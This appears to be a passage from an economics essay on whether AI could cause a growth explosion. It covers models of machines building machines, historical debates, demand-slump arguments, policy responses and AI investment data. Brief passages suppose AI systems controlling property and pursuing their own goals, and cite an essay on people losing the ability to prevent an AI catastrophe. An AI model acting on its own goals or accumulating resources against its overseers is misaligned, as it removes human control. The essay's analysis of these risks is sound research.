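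The labour share rises from 30% to 95% in the first 20 years, the opposite of what happens when machines replace people everywhere. Machine owners reinvest 58% of their income throughout, but their income becomes a very small part of total income.

Households continue to build machines partly because they give up so little consumption by doing so. Moving every machine into the consumer sector would raise consumption by 41% at the start, but by only 1.3% in year 20.

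The benefit of building more machines is just as small, since consumption in year 20 is already within about 2% of its upper limit. Costs that the model leaves out, such as a little land or some human supervision for each machine, could easily exceed this benefit. The result also depends on machines always adding something to consumption. If people and machines worked in fixed proportions, σ and the long-run growth of machines would both be zero.

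Growth of 19% a year is fast but below the usual threshold for an explosion. More productive machines could push growth above that threshold. With the earlier figures for cheap digital workers (an A of 1.5 and 30% depreciation), the number of machines would grow by 59% a year with σ still at 0.5.

### Tugan-Baranovsky's machines

Economists discussed machines that exist only to make machines long before AI. The Russian economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky proposed the idea in 1894 and developed it in German books of 1901 and 1905. Many socialists at the time believed that capitalism would run into trouble because workers were too poor to buy what factories could produce. Tugan-Baranovsky replied that investment could replace consumption as a source of demand, as long as industries grew in the right proportions to one another.

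Sweezy (1970), in *The Theory of Capitalist Development*, quotes the most extreme version of this argument, from Tugan-Baranovsky. Machines replace every worker except one, who runs all the machinery. If the capitalists then decide to consume less, the economy makes iron and coal in order to make more iron and coal, until the minerals run out. Tugan-Baranovsky admitted that it was unrealistic for the workers to disappear and assumed it only to test the theory. The American economist J. B. Clark had described a similar case in 1898, in which capitalists who saved everything above a fixed amount would build "more mills that should make more mills for ever", though he called the case unreal.

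Marxists of every school rejected the argument. Karl Kautsky, their leading theorist at the time, answered that production always remains production for human consumption. In *The Accumulation of Capital*, Luxemburg quotes his explanation of why it can seem otherwise. An old industrial country may specialise in machines that other countries use to make consumer goods, so production can seem independent of consumption if we look only at that country's figures. This is a good reason to look at the whole world rather than one country, but it does not show that production worldwide could not become independent of consumption.

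Bukharin (1925), in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital*, argued that if the iron and coal eventually help to make consumer goods, a huge expansion of mining must lead to a flood of consumer goods that somebody has to buy. If the iron and coal never help to make consumer goods, he argued, mining them has no more economic meaning than if the one remaining worker sat idle all day.

The two-sector model avoids the first half of the dilemma. When σ is below 1, having hundreds of times as many machines does not produce a flood of consumer goods, because human labour limits the output of those goods. On the second half, the model largely supports Bukharin. Households build machines only because the machines add to consumption, and the value of the stock shrinks as that addition becomes negligible. Bukharin also pointed out that Tugan-Baranovsky accepted the theory that machines and materials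 derive their value from the consumer goods they help to make, which implies that iron is worthless if it never becomes part of anything useful to consumers.

Tugan-Baranovsky was right, however, that the number of machines can grow without consumption growing. Luxemburg raised the harder question of what would motivate capitalists to invest endlessly. Howard and King (1989), in *Russian Revisionism and the Development of Marxian Political Economy*, think this criticism went deeper than the others.

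### Who would want the machines

Some people may want machines for reasons other than consumption. Karl Marx, in a passage that Sweezy quotes, compared the industrial capitalist to a miser who builds up productive capital instead of a hoard of gold. But a miser who cares about the market value of wealth would gain little in the levelled-off economy. A stock of machines that grows by 40% a year gains only 2% a year in value, because the price of each machine falls by 38%.

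An owner who cares about what the machines can physically do has a much stronger motive to keep building them. The machines could be weapons, computers for surveillance, or factories that could make either at short notice. Weak consumer demand does not by itself make them less useful for these purposes. Their usefulness may depend on how many machines rivals have, in which case no owner can safely stop building more.

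Such an owner does not need other people's savings. Suppose a state starts with 1% of the machines in the example and uses all of them to make more. Its stock grows by 40% a year while everyone else's grows by 19%, so after about 22 years it owns half of all machines. The state's initial machines were worth only 2.4% of a year's consumption. The later growth does not require anyone to consume less, because machines do all the work of making new machines.

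A state that owned no machines could buy its first ones with tax revenue. In Rebelo's model, a tax on investment lowers growth, but a permanent tax on consumption does not affect the growth rate because it raises the price of consumption equally now and later. With a consumption tax, private investment could therefore continue as before while the state built up its own stock of machines.

The Soviet Union is a partial precedent. Howard and King argue that Tugan-Baranovsky's theory supported the case some Soviet economists made in the 1920s for industrialising rapidly by holding down consumption. Bukharin, who wanted consumer demand to lead growth, accused Trotsky and later Stalin of "applied Tuganism". But Soviet factories needed millions of workers, who had to be fed, so holding down consumption mattered much more there than it would in a state whose factories needed no workers.

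AI systems might also want machines for themselves. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents*, treats humans and machines symmetrically, with humans absorbing consumption spending and machines absorbing investment spending, and argues that an economy of machines alone is feasible. If AI systems controlled property and pursued their own goals, the computers and power stations they built would serve those goals directly, much as consumer goods serve people. The accounts would still record this as investment. Whether this could happen depends on who controls the machines, which cannot be determined from an economic model.

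### When output and capacity give different answers

In the worked example without the state, there are 299 times as many machines after 30 years, but the growth of total output depends on the unit of measurement:

| How output is measured | Output after 30 years, relative to the start |
|---|---|
| In consumer goods | 1.2 times |
| With regularly updated prices | 3.4 times |
| At first-year prices | 120 times |
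| In machine services | 27,000 times |

The last row measures everything in the hours of machine time it would buy. Human services become extremely expensive by this standard, so measured income rises even faster than the number of machines. Ray and Mookherjee use machine services as their unit when they prove that income grows without bound even if machines can never fully take over some final goods, such as live music. That result is compatible with consumption levelling off, as it does here. They also suggest that one live concert might serve an ever larger audience, which would let a fixed amount of human work support more consumption.

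Updated prices are best for judging how much people gain from growth, because a machine that hardly adds to consumption should count for little. They are much less useful for judging power. Suppose again that a state starts with 1% of the machines and reinvests everything. In year 30 the total number of machines is growing by about 37% a year, but measured output is growing by only 1.8%, even if statisticians count every machine the state builds at its market price. Erdil and Besiroglu's definition depends only on measured output, so it does not count this as a growth explosion, even though the machines would probably add greatly to the state's military power.

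An essay on AI forecasting, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. It focuses on the point when people lose most of their ability to prevent an AI catastrophe, which it argues could come before economic growth speeds up. In one scenario, rival superpowers keep their best AI technology to themselves, so it never reaches the wider economy. In another, an AI system that costs a million dollars a day is too expensive to replace ordinary workers but still worth using to gain political power.

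The essay's historical example is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth did not pick up strongly until around 1850. This shows that power can shift decisively without fast growth, though the essay warns against relying heavily on the analogy. Unlike machines that multiply, European ships did not build other ships. Most of the essay's scenarios also involve a delay before growth accelerates, whereas in the two-sector model measured growth can stay low permanently.

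Physical quantities such as electricity use, mining output and computing capacity would be better evidence of an explosion in machines than GDP. They also show how long it could last. Trammell and Korinek note that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. If energy use rose in proportion to the number of machines, it would match incoming sunlight in about 45 years at 19% annual growth, and in about 21 years at 40%.

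## Whether weak consumer demand could shrink output

In the models so far, consumers or investors buy everything that machines make. According to a popular argument, this might not happen, because workers who lose their jobs to AI would stop buying, and firms that could not sell their goods would stop investing. Output would then fall even though machines could produce more than ever.

### From Martin Ford to "ghost GDP"

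The writer Martin Ford made this argument in *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009), and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier made a similar one in *Who Owns the Future?* (2013). Imas illustrates it with an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants at most 10 of each per day. When nets start to work by themselves, the workers move to the coconut groves and output rises. When machines take over the groves as well, the workers earn nothing. The owners together want only 200 units a day, so most of the machines' capacity of 10,000 goes unused.

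In February 2026, some investors blamed a fall in share prices on a note with the same premise, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*. James Van Geelen, founder of the firm Citrini Research, wrote it with the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah. In their story, AI is "fantastic for profits and disastrous for demand", as Brady (2026) put it in Fortune. By June 2028, unemployment has reached 10.2% and American shares have fallen 38% from their peak, according to Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026). Output keeps growing, but it is "ghost GDP", which benefits the owners of computing power and never reaches consumers. The preface, which OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* reproduces, calls this "a scenario, not a prediction".

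The Economist replied in *The Citrini effect* (2026) that the note "gets its economics wrong". In the early 19th century, David Ricardo argued that an economy cannot produce too much of everything, because what people produce is also the income they use to buy other things. John Maynard Keynes later explained that it can, if firms sell their goods and hold on to the cash. But if AI companies did that, GDP would fall, whereas in Citrini's scenario it grows. The Economist adds that AI companies are desperate to spend their cash on data centres and that governments know how to fight a slump.

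The accounting supports this reply. Output can grow while consumption collapses only if investment rises by more than consumption falls. Firms don't stockpile unsold goods for long, so an economy like Citrini's would have to be building machines very quickly, as in a growth explosion. Output could still shrink if, as Keynes described, owners neither consumed nor invested.

### Imas's arithmetic

Imas's model shows how large such a fall could be. Firms produce only what consumers buy, whatever their machines could make. Workers spend 90% of any extra income and owners spend 20%. People also have some baseline consumption that does not depend on their current income. Output is then

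Y = baseline + (share of extra income spent) × Y

which gives

Y = baseline / (1 − share of extra income spent)

Before AI, workers receive 60% of income and baseline consumption is 38. Workers spend 90% of extra income and everyone else spends 20%, so together they spend 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 62%. Output is therefore 38/(1 − 0.62) = 100.

AI then cuts the labour share to 5% and lowers prices by 30%. Because people already have nearly enough of most things, lower prices raise baseline consumption only to 40. The share of extra income that people spend drops to 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2, or 23.5%. Output falls to 40/0.765, which is about 52.

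Output falls in steps. If firms kept producing 100 units, consumers would buy only 63.5. If firms cut production to 63.5, incomes fall too, and consumers buy only about 55. When firms cut production to that level, consumers buy about 53, and output soon settles just above 52.

The result depends heavily on how much baseline consumption responds to lower prices:

| Baseline consumption after AI | Output with a labour share of 5% | Labour share below which output shrinks |
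|---|---|---|
| 40 | 52 | 57% |
| 57 | 75 | 33% |
| 70 | 92 | 14% |
| 80 | 105 | none |

Imas concludes that the labour share would have to fall a long way before output shrank. That is true in the lower rows of the table, but in Imas's own example a fall from 60% to just under 57% would be enough, because people in the example want hardly anything more. It is doubtful that wants are that limited, as an earlier section discussed.

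A more important assumption in Imas's model is that nobody invests the money that owners do not spend. Without investment, output has to fall until total saving is zero. At an output of 100, people would leave 36.5 units unconsumed. If firms used those units to build machines, output would stay at 100 and the saving rate would be 36.5%, close to the 40% that makes the example economy grow by 10% a year. In Edhan and Hellman's model, the same shift of income to owners who spend little helps finance further automation.

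### Adding investment

Imas acknowledges that this assumption is strong, and a second version adds investment. Before AI, investment is 15% of output and the capital stock is three times yearly output. After the labour share collapses, keeping output at 100 would require investing more than half of it. Imas considers this unrealistic unless there are many more profitable projects than today. Instead, output falls to about 37, and the capital stock shrinks by a similar proportion.

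These numbers apply if firms keep investing 15% of their sales and baseline consumption stays at 23. Keeping output at 100 would require investing 53.5% of it. That is far above present rates, but people in the example economy choose to save 58% when η is 2. With Imas's ratio of capital to output, investing 53.5% of output would make the capital stock grow by about 13% a year. The same saving could produce either a deep slump or very fast growth, depending on whether firms want to invest it.

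Interest rates normally keep saving and investment in balance. When people want to save more than firms want to invest, lenders compete for borrowers and rates fall. Projects that were not worth financing at 5% become worthwhile at 2%, and some savers decide to consume more. The natural rate is the interest rate at which the economy uses all its workers and machines.

### When interest rates cannot fall far enough

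Interest rates cannot fall much below zero, because few people will lend at such rates when they can hold cash at zero interest instead. Economists call this limit the zero lower bound.

Investment depends on the real interest rate, which is the stated rate minus expected inflation. If people expect prices to rise by 2% a year, a stated rate of zero is a real rate of −2%. If they expect prices to fall, the real rate is positive even when the stated rate is zero. If the 30% fall in prices in Imas's example took three years, cash would gain about 13% a year in purchasing power, and a machine would have to earn more than that to be worth buying. A central bank could avoid this problem by keeping overall prices from falling, even as the products of AI became cheaper relative to everything else.

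When the natural interest rate is below the lowest feasible rate, the economy is in a liquidity trap. People want to save more than firms want to invest, and income falls until the excess saving disappears. Weak sales discourage investment further, so the capital stock may shrink as well.

A growth explosion requires nearly the opposite condition. In the example economy, a new machine earns 40% a year. At an interest rate of zero, or even 13%, everybody would want to borrow and build machines, so the natural rate is far above the lower bound. Even a milder AI boom could raise the natural rate, and Rachel (2025) lists AI investment among several factors that could do so in the coming years.

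A machine earns a 40% return only if somebody wants what it makes. When machines can make more machines, the buyer can be another investor, so the return does not depend on consumers. But if every firm expects the others to stop investing, each has a reason to stop too, which can make the expectation come true. An owner whose machines build more machines for its own use avoids this problem because it needs no customers.

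Low returns are more likely when people remain essential. In the two-sector example from the previous section, consumption levels off and the return on machines, measured in consumer goods, falls to 2% a year. If prices fell by more than 2% a year, cash would be a better investment than machines. Owners who also value wealth for its own sake accept an even lower return, possibly a negative one. The desire for status or power that supports saving in good times can therefore make a liquidity trap more likely once returns have fallen.

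However, a slump in that economy would not follow Ford's story, because workers provide the scarce services and receive most of the income, so they can afford to consume. His story fits best when AI replaces many workers but new machines are only slightly cheaper than the people they replace. Income then shifts to people who spend less of it, without a large rise in the return on investment.

### Formal models from 2026

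Fornaro and Wolf study such a case in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (2026). In their model, workers consume everything they earn. Capitalists, the richest tenth of households, own all the capital and value wealth for its own sake. AI raises capital's share of income from 40% to 43%, which would raise output by 10% if the economy stayed at full employment.

If the central bank instead keeps the real interest rate fixed, output falls by 7%. At a given rate, capitalists want to hold a fixed amount of wealth, which brings them a fixed income. If output starts at 100 and capital receives 40% of it, that income is 40. When capital's share rises to 43%, output has to fall to 93 to keep capital income at 40. Workers' income drops from 60 to 53 because both output and their share of it fall.

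Each firm still gains by automating, because it saves the wage and loses only a little of its own sales. Fornaro and Wolf call the combined effect a "paradox of productivity". They do not predict a slump, and they note that AI could raise demand if people invested and consumed more because they expected faster growth.

If the central bank adjusts the interest rate to maintain full employment, the economy booms instead of slumping. The natural rate rises at first because firms invest heavily to use the new technology. Once they have built the new capital, the rate falls below its starting level because workers receive a smaller share of income. In a version where safe bonds initially pay only 0.5%, the rate eventually reaches zero and the economy enters a liquidity trap.

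With full automation, the same numbers rule out the slump. A unit of capital would produce 0.24 units a year and lose 0.15 to depreciation, leaving a return of 9%. If the interest rate stayed at 5.5%, as in the slump, firms would have an incentive to borrow and invest without limit. A 9% return is still too low for an explosion. If people remained essential for even a few tasks, returns could eventually fall as capital accumulated, and a trap would again be possible.

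*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) examines why firms keep automating even when it reduces demand for their products. Suppose a worker costs 100 and AI can do the same work for 30. The displaced worker replaces 30% of the lost income, and workers spend half of their income on the industry's products. The industry then loses 35 in sales, but if it has ten equal firms, the one that automates loses only 3.5. Firms eventually stop because each further task is harder to automate, but by then they have automated about 1.9 times as many tasks as would maximise their combined profits.

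This explains why competition can lead to too much automation, but it does not show that output shrinks. In the basic model, firms produce as much as before and lower their prices until they have sold everything. The model also covers only one industry, and in the basic version owners spend nothing there. If they spent their profits on robots or power stations, that spending would count as lost demand even though it created sales in other industries.

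*Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion from similar assumptions. AI shifts income to owners who save more, which gradually lowers interest rates. Lower rates make a larger capital stock worth keeping, and workers end up earning higher wages. The economy may need a period of excessive optimism to reach this outcome, because investors who value AI companies correctly will not start the boom by themselves.

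In both Caballero's model and Fornaro and Wolf's, interest rates fall in the long run because income shifts to owners who save more. The models differ on whether the lower rates increase investment or reach their lower bound first.

Imas concludes that AI probably will not shrink the economy. That would require nearly complete automation, owners who never find anything new to want, and governments that do nothing in response. Imas does expect weak demand to push growth towards the lower end of forecasts. This milder outcome also occurs only if some of the owners' saving goes uninvested. In an economy that uses all its capacity, growth is faster when owners consume less.

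### Policies that sustain demand

Governments can move income to people who will spend it. In Imas's first example, each unit that moves from owners to workers adds 0.7 units of consumption. Restoring output to 100 would take a transfer of 52 units, which would bring workers' share of income back to about 57%.

Imas prefers a public wealth fund that pays dividends to all citizens, as Alaska's Permanent Fund does. People could not sell their stakes, so they would still have some capital if they lost their wages. A tax on AI companies, by contrast, might discourage investment. To prevent the slump in the example by itself, the fund would need to own about 55% of all capital, even if it paid out all its profits. It could be much smaller if some of the remaining saving paid for investment.

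Broad ownership matters because gains in share prices raise current consumption only slightly. Bayraktar estimates from American data that an extra dollar of share value created by AI profits adds about 1.6 cents to consumption. The contrast with Imas's 20 cents is smaller than it looks, because a dollar of shares that earns 5% provides only 5 cents of income a year.

When the economy is already using all its workers and machines, transfers slow growth because the extra consumption takes resources away from investment. At Imas's spending rates, moving 10% of output from owners to workers would lower the saving rate by seven percentage points, which would reduce growth in the example economy by 3.5 points. A public fund could limit this effect by reinvesting most of its profits during a boom and paying larger dividends in a slump.

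Fornaro and Wolf find the same pattern for employment subsidies funded by taxes on capitalists. At full employment, the subsidies raise workers' consumption, the central bank has to raise interest rates, and investment falls. In a liquidity trap, they increase both consumption and investment, because firms expect to sell more. Subsidies also make workers cheaper to employ, but this advantage would fade as fewer jobs remained for people.

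Any lasting transfer also needs a tax base. In Wossnig's *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), governments that tax enough can build up a public fund, while those that promise a basic income on too small a tax base run up ever-growing debts. Funding transfers is harder for a country that imports its AI, because many of the profits go abroad, where most taxes do not reach them. The simulation cannot show whether transfers prevent a slump, because Wossnig assumes the economy always produces as much as it can.

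Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a basic income would not stop excessive automation, because it would not change how much each firm saves by replacing a worker. They favour a tax on automation equal to the sales that competitors lose when a firm automates a task, which is 31.5 per task in the example above. Such a tax might prevent some unprofitable automation, but it would also slow the spread of machines, which a growth explosion depends on.

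#### Monetary policy

Central banks can respond fastest to weak demand. The Economist mentions lower interest rates and bond purchases, along with government handouts. The Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* recommends the same kind of response if the current AI investment boom collapses. Imas argues, however, that cheaper borrowing does not help when workers have no income and owners do not want to buy anything more. That argument holds only if firms have nothing worth building at any feasible interest rate.

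Lower interest rates have other drawbacks. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, automation initially reduces the demand for workers, so keeping them all employed requires lower real wages. Employers rarely cut wages in money terms, so real wages fall through higher prices. The central bank then has to choose between inflation and unemployment. Brault, Haghighi and Yang (2026), in *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy*, add that interest rates affect demand across the whole economy and cannot target the industries where AI replaces workers.

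When interest rates are at their lower bound, a government can still borrow and invest itself. If it can borrow at a real rate of zero, even a power station that earns 2% a year is worth building. Unlike a transfer, this would sustain both demand and reinvestment.

### Delay or prevention

A slump would probably delay a growth explosion rather than prevent it. In Imas's second example, the capital stock falls to about 37% of its original level. If 5% of capital wears out each year, that fall would take 19 years even with no investment, so governments would have a long time to respond. Once investment recovered, capital growing by 13% a year would regain its old level in about eight years.

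Technology could keep improving in the meantime, since ideas do not wear out as machines do, although a long slump would reduce the money available for research. NPR's *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?* (2026) describes research on past recessions suggesting that downturns can accelerate automation. Firms might resume investing after the slump with better machines and fewer jobs left to automate.

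The timing of a slump could matter more than its depth. In Caballero's model, if optimism about AI fades before the capital stock reaches a threshold, the economy returns to its old state and stays there until optimism returns. If it fades later, share prices fall but the machines remain, and their owners keep investing. An early crash could therefore postpone a growth explosion for a long time, even if the technology to start one already existed.

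Weak demand could permanently prevent an explosion only if it kept the return on new machines below the lowest feasible interest rate however much the machines improved, and if no government or wealthy owner were willing to build them for other reasons, such as military power. Returns would be most likely to stay that low if people were still needed to provide what consumers want. But human labour would then already limit the growth of consumption, and weak demand would mainly add unemployment to an economy that was growing slowly anyway.

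## What investment, spending and interest rates show so far

Weak demand may limit investment later, but it has not yet stopped companies from building data centres. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) add up the capital spending of the five American companies that build most AI infrastructure: Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

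| Year | Spending | Share of US output | Share of US private fixed investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% | 3% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% | 4% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% | 7% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% | 14% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% | 19% |

The 2026 figure comes mostly from the companies' own forecasts. No company had published one for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter estimated that year's spending from leases, contracts and other commitments.

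The percentages compare worldwide spending with American output, so they overstate the share of its output that the United States invests in AI. The 2026 total is about 0.6% of world output, which is about four times American output. Some of the spending is also for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Even so, the increase is very large by past standards. Investment in telecommunications peaked at about 1.5% of American output in the boom of the late 1990s.

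### Results from October 2026

Spending has since run ahead of these forecasts. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, reports that four of the five companies (all except Oracle) spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They now expect to spend $720–740 billion over the full year, while Wachter and Wachter's figures for the same four add up to $690 billion. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

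Part of the increase in spending reflects higher prices and buys no extra computing power. Amazon raised its 2026 spending forecast from $200 billion to $220 billion mainly because memory chips had become more expensive, according to *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period* (D'Innocenzio, 2026).

The companies also have less cash left to pay for further increases. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left from operations after capital spending, at $62 billion over the past 12 months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon (2026) reported an outflow of $42 billion over the same period. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, reports that Alphabet's capital spending in the third quarter was 121% of its cash from operations, and that the company sold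 $12.4 billion of shares and $28.7 billion of notes.

Until recently, these companies could finance AI by reinvesting their profits. Further growth in spending will depend more on whether investors will lend to them or buy their shares. Alphabet's share price fell sharply after its October results, which suggests that investors will accept only so much spending, although the company had no trouble raising the money.

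AI capital is already growing at an explosive rate. If a quarter of it wears out each year, as Wachter and Wachter assume, their spending figures imply that the stock grew by about 30% in 2025 and will grow by nearly 60% in 2026. But it will make up only about 2% of all American capital at the end of 2026, so it has little effect on overall economic growth.

### What the spending implies about productivity

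Companies that expect their machines to become more productive want more of them. Wachter and Wachter turn this around and ask how large a rise in productivity would make the investment worthwhile. In their model, the AI sector's output is

Y = z^(2/3) × K^(1/3)

where z is productivity and K is capital. With this formula, the most profitable amount of capital is proportional to z. If productivity rises m-fold, companies want m times as much capital.

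Wachter and Wachter assume that the $155 billion the five companies spent in 2022 was just enough to replace worn-out capital. With 25% depreciation, they must have owned $620 billion of it. After productivity rises, they replace one year's wear, expand the stock to m times its old size, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years. Their total spending in billions of dollars is

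620 × (0.25 + (m − 1) + 0.75m)

Actual and projected spending for 2024–2027 totals $2,452 billion, which makes m about 2.7. The AI sector started at about 3% of the American economy, so multiplying its output by 2.7 adds roughly 5% to total output by 2030.

This 5% is the bottom of Wachter and Wachter's range. They get the rest by assuming a 50% chance of another productivity jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030. One more jump would bring the extra growth to 20%, and two to 58%. They call the last case "singularity", but 58% over seven years averages about 7% a year, well below the threshold for a growth explosion.

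The lower figure is more robust than the upper one. If only half of the 2022 spending was for AI, the extra output is still about 5%, because although the AI sector starts out half as large, the implied productivity jump rises from 2.7-fold to 4.4-fold. But two more jumps of that size would raise the total to about 130% instead of 58%.

#### Bubbles and races

All this assumes the companies are right about what their investment will earn. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the spending could be a bubble. It could also be a race in which each company invests as if it will win, although not all of them can.

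To test the second possibility, they repeat the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied productivity gain ranges from 2-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle. Each company therefore expects a large return, but some of that return could come from taking rivals' customers, which would give it a reason to want more data centres even if AI added nothing to total output.

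Wasted investment would not necessarily mean that the technology had failed. Americans eventually abandoned about 63% of their railway track, but income per person nearly tripled between 1850 and 1910, when they built most of it. Wachter and Wachter argue that the later decline came from competition with cars and does not show that the railways were a mistake. AI hardware has less time to produce a return, since most of it needs replacing within a few years. Wachter and Wachter also point out that the AI boom is so far visible in investment data but not in productivity data.

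### How fast and how far investment can rise

So far, AI has changed what Americans invest in more than how much they invest. According to Wachter and Wachter's figures, private fixed investment fell slightly, from 18.4% of output in 2022 to 17.8% in 2024, while AI spending rose. Government investment adds another three or four percentage points.

AI spending can grow this fast for only a few years before total investment has to rise, unless other countries' savings pay for much of it. If AI spending kept growing by 44% a year, the rate projected for 2027, it would reach 18% of American output in about 2032. All private fixed investment makes up that share today. If AI spending kept doubling each year, as in 2026, it would reach 18% by about 2029.

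China has invested a much larger share of its output than the United States does now. Its investment rose from about a third of output in 2000 to a peak of about 47% in 2011. Under full automation, with today's American ratio of output to capital and 5% depreciation, investing 47% of output would give growth of about 14% a year. Growth of 30% a year at that investment rate would require machines nearly twice as productive.

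China's rate rose by little more than one percentage point a year. At that pace, the United States would take over 20 years to reach 47%. Governments can move resources much faster in a war. American military spending rose from about 2% of output in 1940 to around 40% in 1943 and 1944, or roughly ten points a year. At that pace, the same increase in investment would take less than three years.

The war is an imperfect precedent because most of the money paid for soldiers and weapons, not for machines that could make more machines. Private investment fell, and the government rationed consumer goods and stopped civilian car production. The United States also had many unemployed workers in 1940. Still, the war shows that an economy can shift a much larger share of output away from consumption within a few years if its government is determined enough.

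Physical supply may limit the pace of investment even when the money is available. In Wachter and Wachter's model, if nothing slowed companies down, a second productivity jump in 2029 would lead them to invest $5.8 trillion that year, more than all current American private fixed investment. Wachter and Wachter therefore assume that companies can close only a third of the gap between actual and desired capital each year. Amazon told investors in the summer that even $220 billion would not buy enough capacity to meet the year's demand.

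High investment has also never produced growth close to 30% a year for long. Among the fastest sustained episodes that Wachter and Wachter list, income per person rose tenfold in Japan between 1945 and 1970 and thirteenfold in South Korea between 1960 and 1990. That is growth of 9% or 10% a year, and both countries could copy technology from other countries. China still invests about 40% of its output but now grows only about half as fast as it did in the 2000s. We would expect this slowdown from diminishing returns in an economy that still needs human workers.

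### Why companies invest less than some models recommend

Actual spending on AI is large by historical standards but small compared with what would be optimal in some models. In Epoch AI's GATE model (2025), computing power determines how many tasks AI can do, automation raises output, and a planner decides how much of that output to invest. Under the model's standard settings, it would be worthwhile to invest trillions of dollars in AI right away, far more than companies spent in 2025. Trammell and Korinek cite GATE among the partly speculative models in which AI could automate nearly all research within several years.

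A rough calculation shows why the optimal investment can be so large. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has predicted "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Wachter and Wachter interpret his numbers as 300 million additional workers who each produce $175,000 a year, which would add $52 trillion to annual output. If investing more now could bring this workforce forward by one year, a planner certain of success would pay up to $52 trillion.

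A company would pay much less. If it sees a 10% chance that the investment will work and expects to keep 10% of the gains, with the rest going to customers and competitors, the investment is worth $0.52 trillion to it. That is between what the five companies spent in 2025 and what they expected to spend in 2026.

The planner in GATE considers all the benefits to society and knows how much automation a given amount of computing power will bring. Real investors do neither. They also have to wait for chip factories and power stations to be built, although GATE allows for some of the costs of expanding quickly.

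The gap between actual and optimal investment is therefore only weak evidence that companies doubt an explosion. They might be confident in the technology but expect competition to eliminate most of the profit. Governments could then have a reason to subsidise AI investment, unless the dangers of moving faster outweighed the benefits.

### Nordhaus's tests

Company spending reflects what managers expect, while economic statistics might show whether an explosion has actually begun. William Nordhaus proposed a set of tests for this in 2015, and a journal published them in 2021. A revised draft, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017), applies them to American data.

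#### Consumer demand

Growth could speed up if people spent a growing share of their income on the products whose prices fall fastest, the reverse of the Baumol effect. Nordhaus tests this by comparing changes in prices and spending across 89 categories of American consumption since 1929. The categories with the fastest-falling prices instead lost a little of their share of spending, but this has slowed consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

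Information products were an exception. Prices for a group that includes telephones, internet services and video fell steadily, and the group's share of spending rose. But even if all consumption followed this pattern, growth would not reach a singularity, because the total rate would only approach that of the fastest-growing products.

#### Production

In Nordhaus's simulation of a singularity, capital becomes 10% more productive every year, the number of workers is constant, and the elasticity of substitution σ between capital and labour is 1.25. Growth rises slowly at first and becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. The model predicts several changes that should be visible before then:

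| Prediction | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour is above 1 | Estimates are close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Fails |
| Capital's share of income rises | It has risen by nearly 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Passes |
| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | The ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Fails |
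| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Its share has risen, mainly because of software and other intellectual property | Passes |
| Hidden improvements in information technology raise productivity in other industries | There is no broad acceleration | Fails |

The last test addresses the claim that official statistics miss much of the progress in computing. If companies outside the computing industry were using much better computers than the statistics record, their output should rise faster than their measured inputs can explain.

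Nordhaus defines a singularity as growth of 20% a year and also estimates how far away it is. In the simulation, growth reaches that rate when capital receives about 80% of income. If capital's share keeps rising at its recent pace, it will reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. The share of information capital would take more than a century to reach the same level.

These dates depend heavily on assuming that past trends continue at a similar pace, whereas growth would accelerate in an explosion. This assumption makes a large difference. For example, if AI capital is 2% of all capital and its share grows by 45% a year, it will pass half in about nine years. That is not a forecast either, because spending on AI would reach the limits on total investment before then.

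Trammell and Korinek report that one of them has updated the analysis to 2025 and that the conclusions do not change. The update also finds little sign in the supply chains for robots and computer equipment that machines are about to multiply rapidly by making more machines. Jones and Tonetti's finding that computers receive a falling share of income supports the same conclusion. None of this evidence covers the doubling of AI investment in 2026, though a single year of high investment would probably not reverse most of the results.

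#### Would there be any warning?

The tests apply to only one path to an explosion, in which capital gradually replaces labour throughout the economy. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post about the first version of the paper, asks whether any of the other possible models fits the data better.

Trammell and Korinek point out that an explosion that begins with automated research would give little warning in economic data. AI systems might do only part of the research for years and then take over the rest within a short time. Until then, productivity growth and capital's share of income could look normal.

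This reply is a good reason not to treat Nordhaus's results as proof that an explosion is far away. But ordinary statistics are hardly any evidence for a theory just because it predicts them. Better evidence would come from AI companies, such as data on how much their research speeds up when their models improve. The reply also applies mainly to the start of an explosion, because the machines needed for growth of 30% a year would show up in the investment figures.

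### What interest rates should show

People who expect to be much richer in a few years have less reason to save now. They will lend only at a high interest rate, and they will want to borrow against their future income. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish use this to test whether investors expect transformative AI. The rule for consumption growth from earlier, solved for the interest rate, gives

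r = ρ + η × growth rate of consumption

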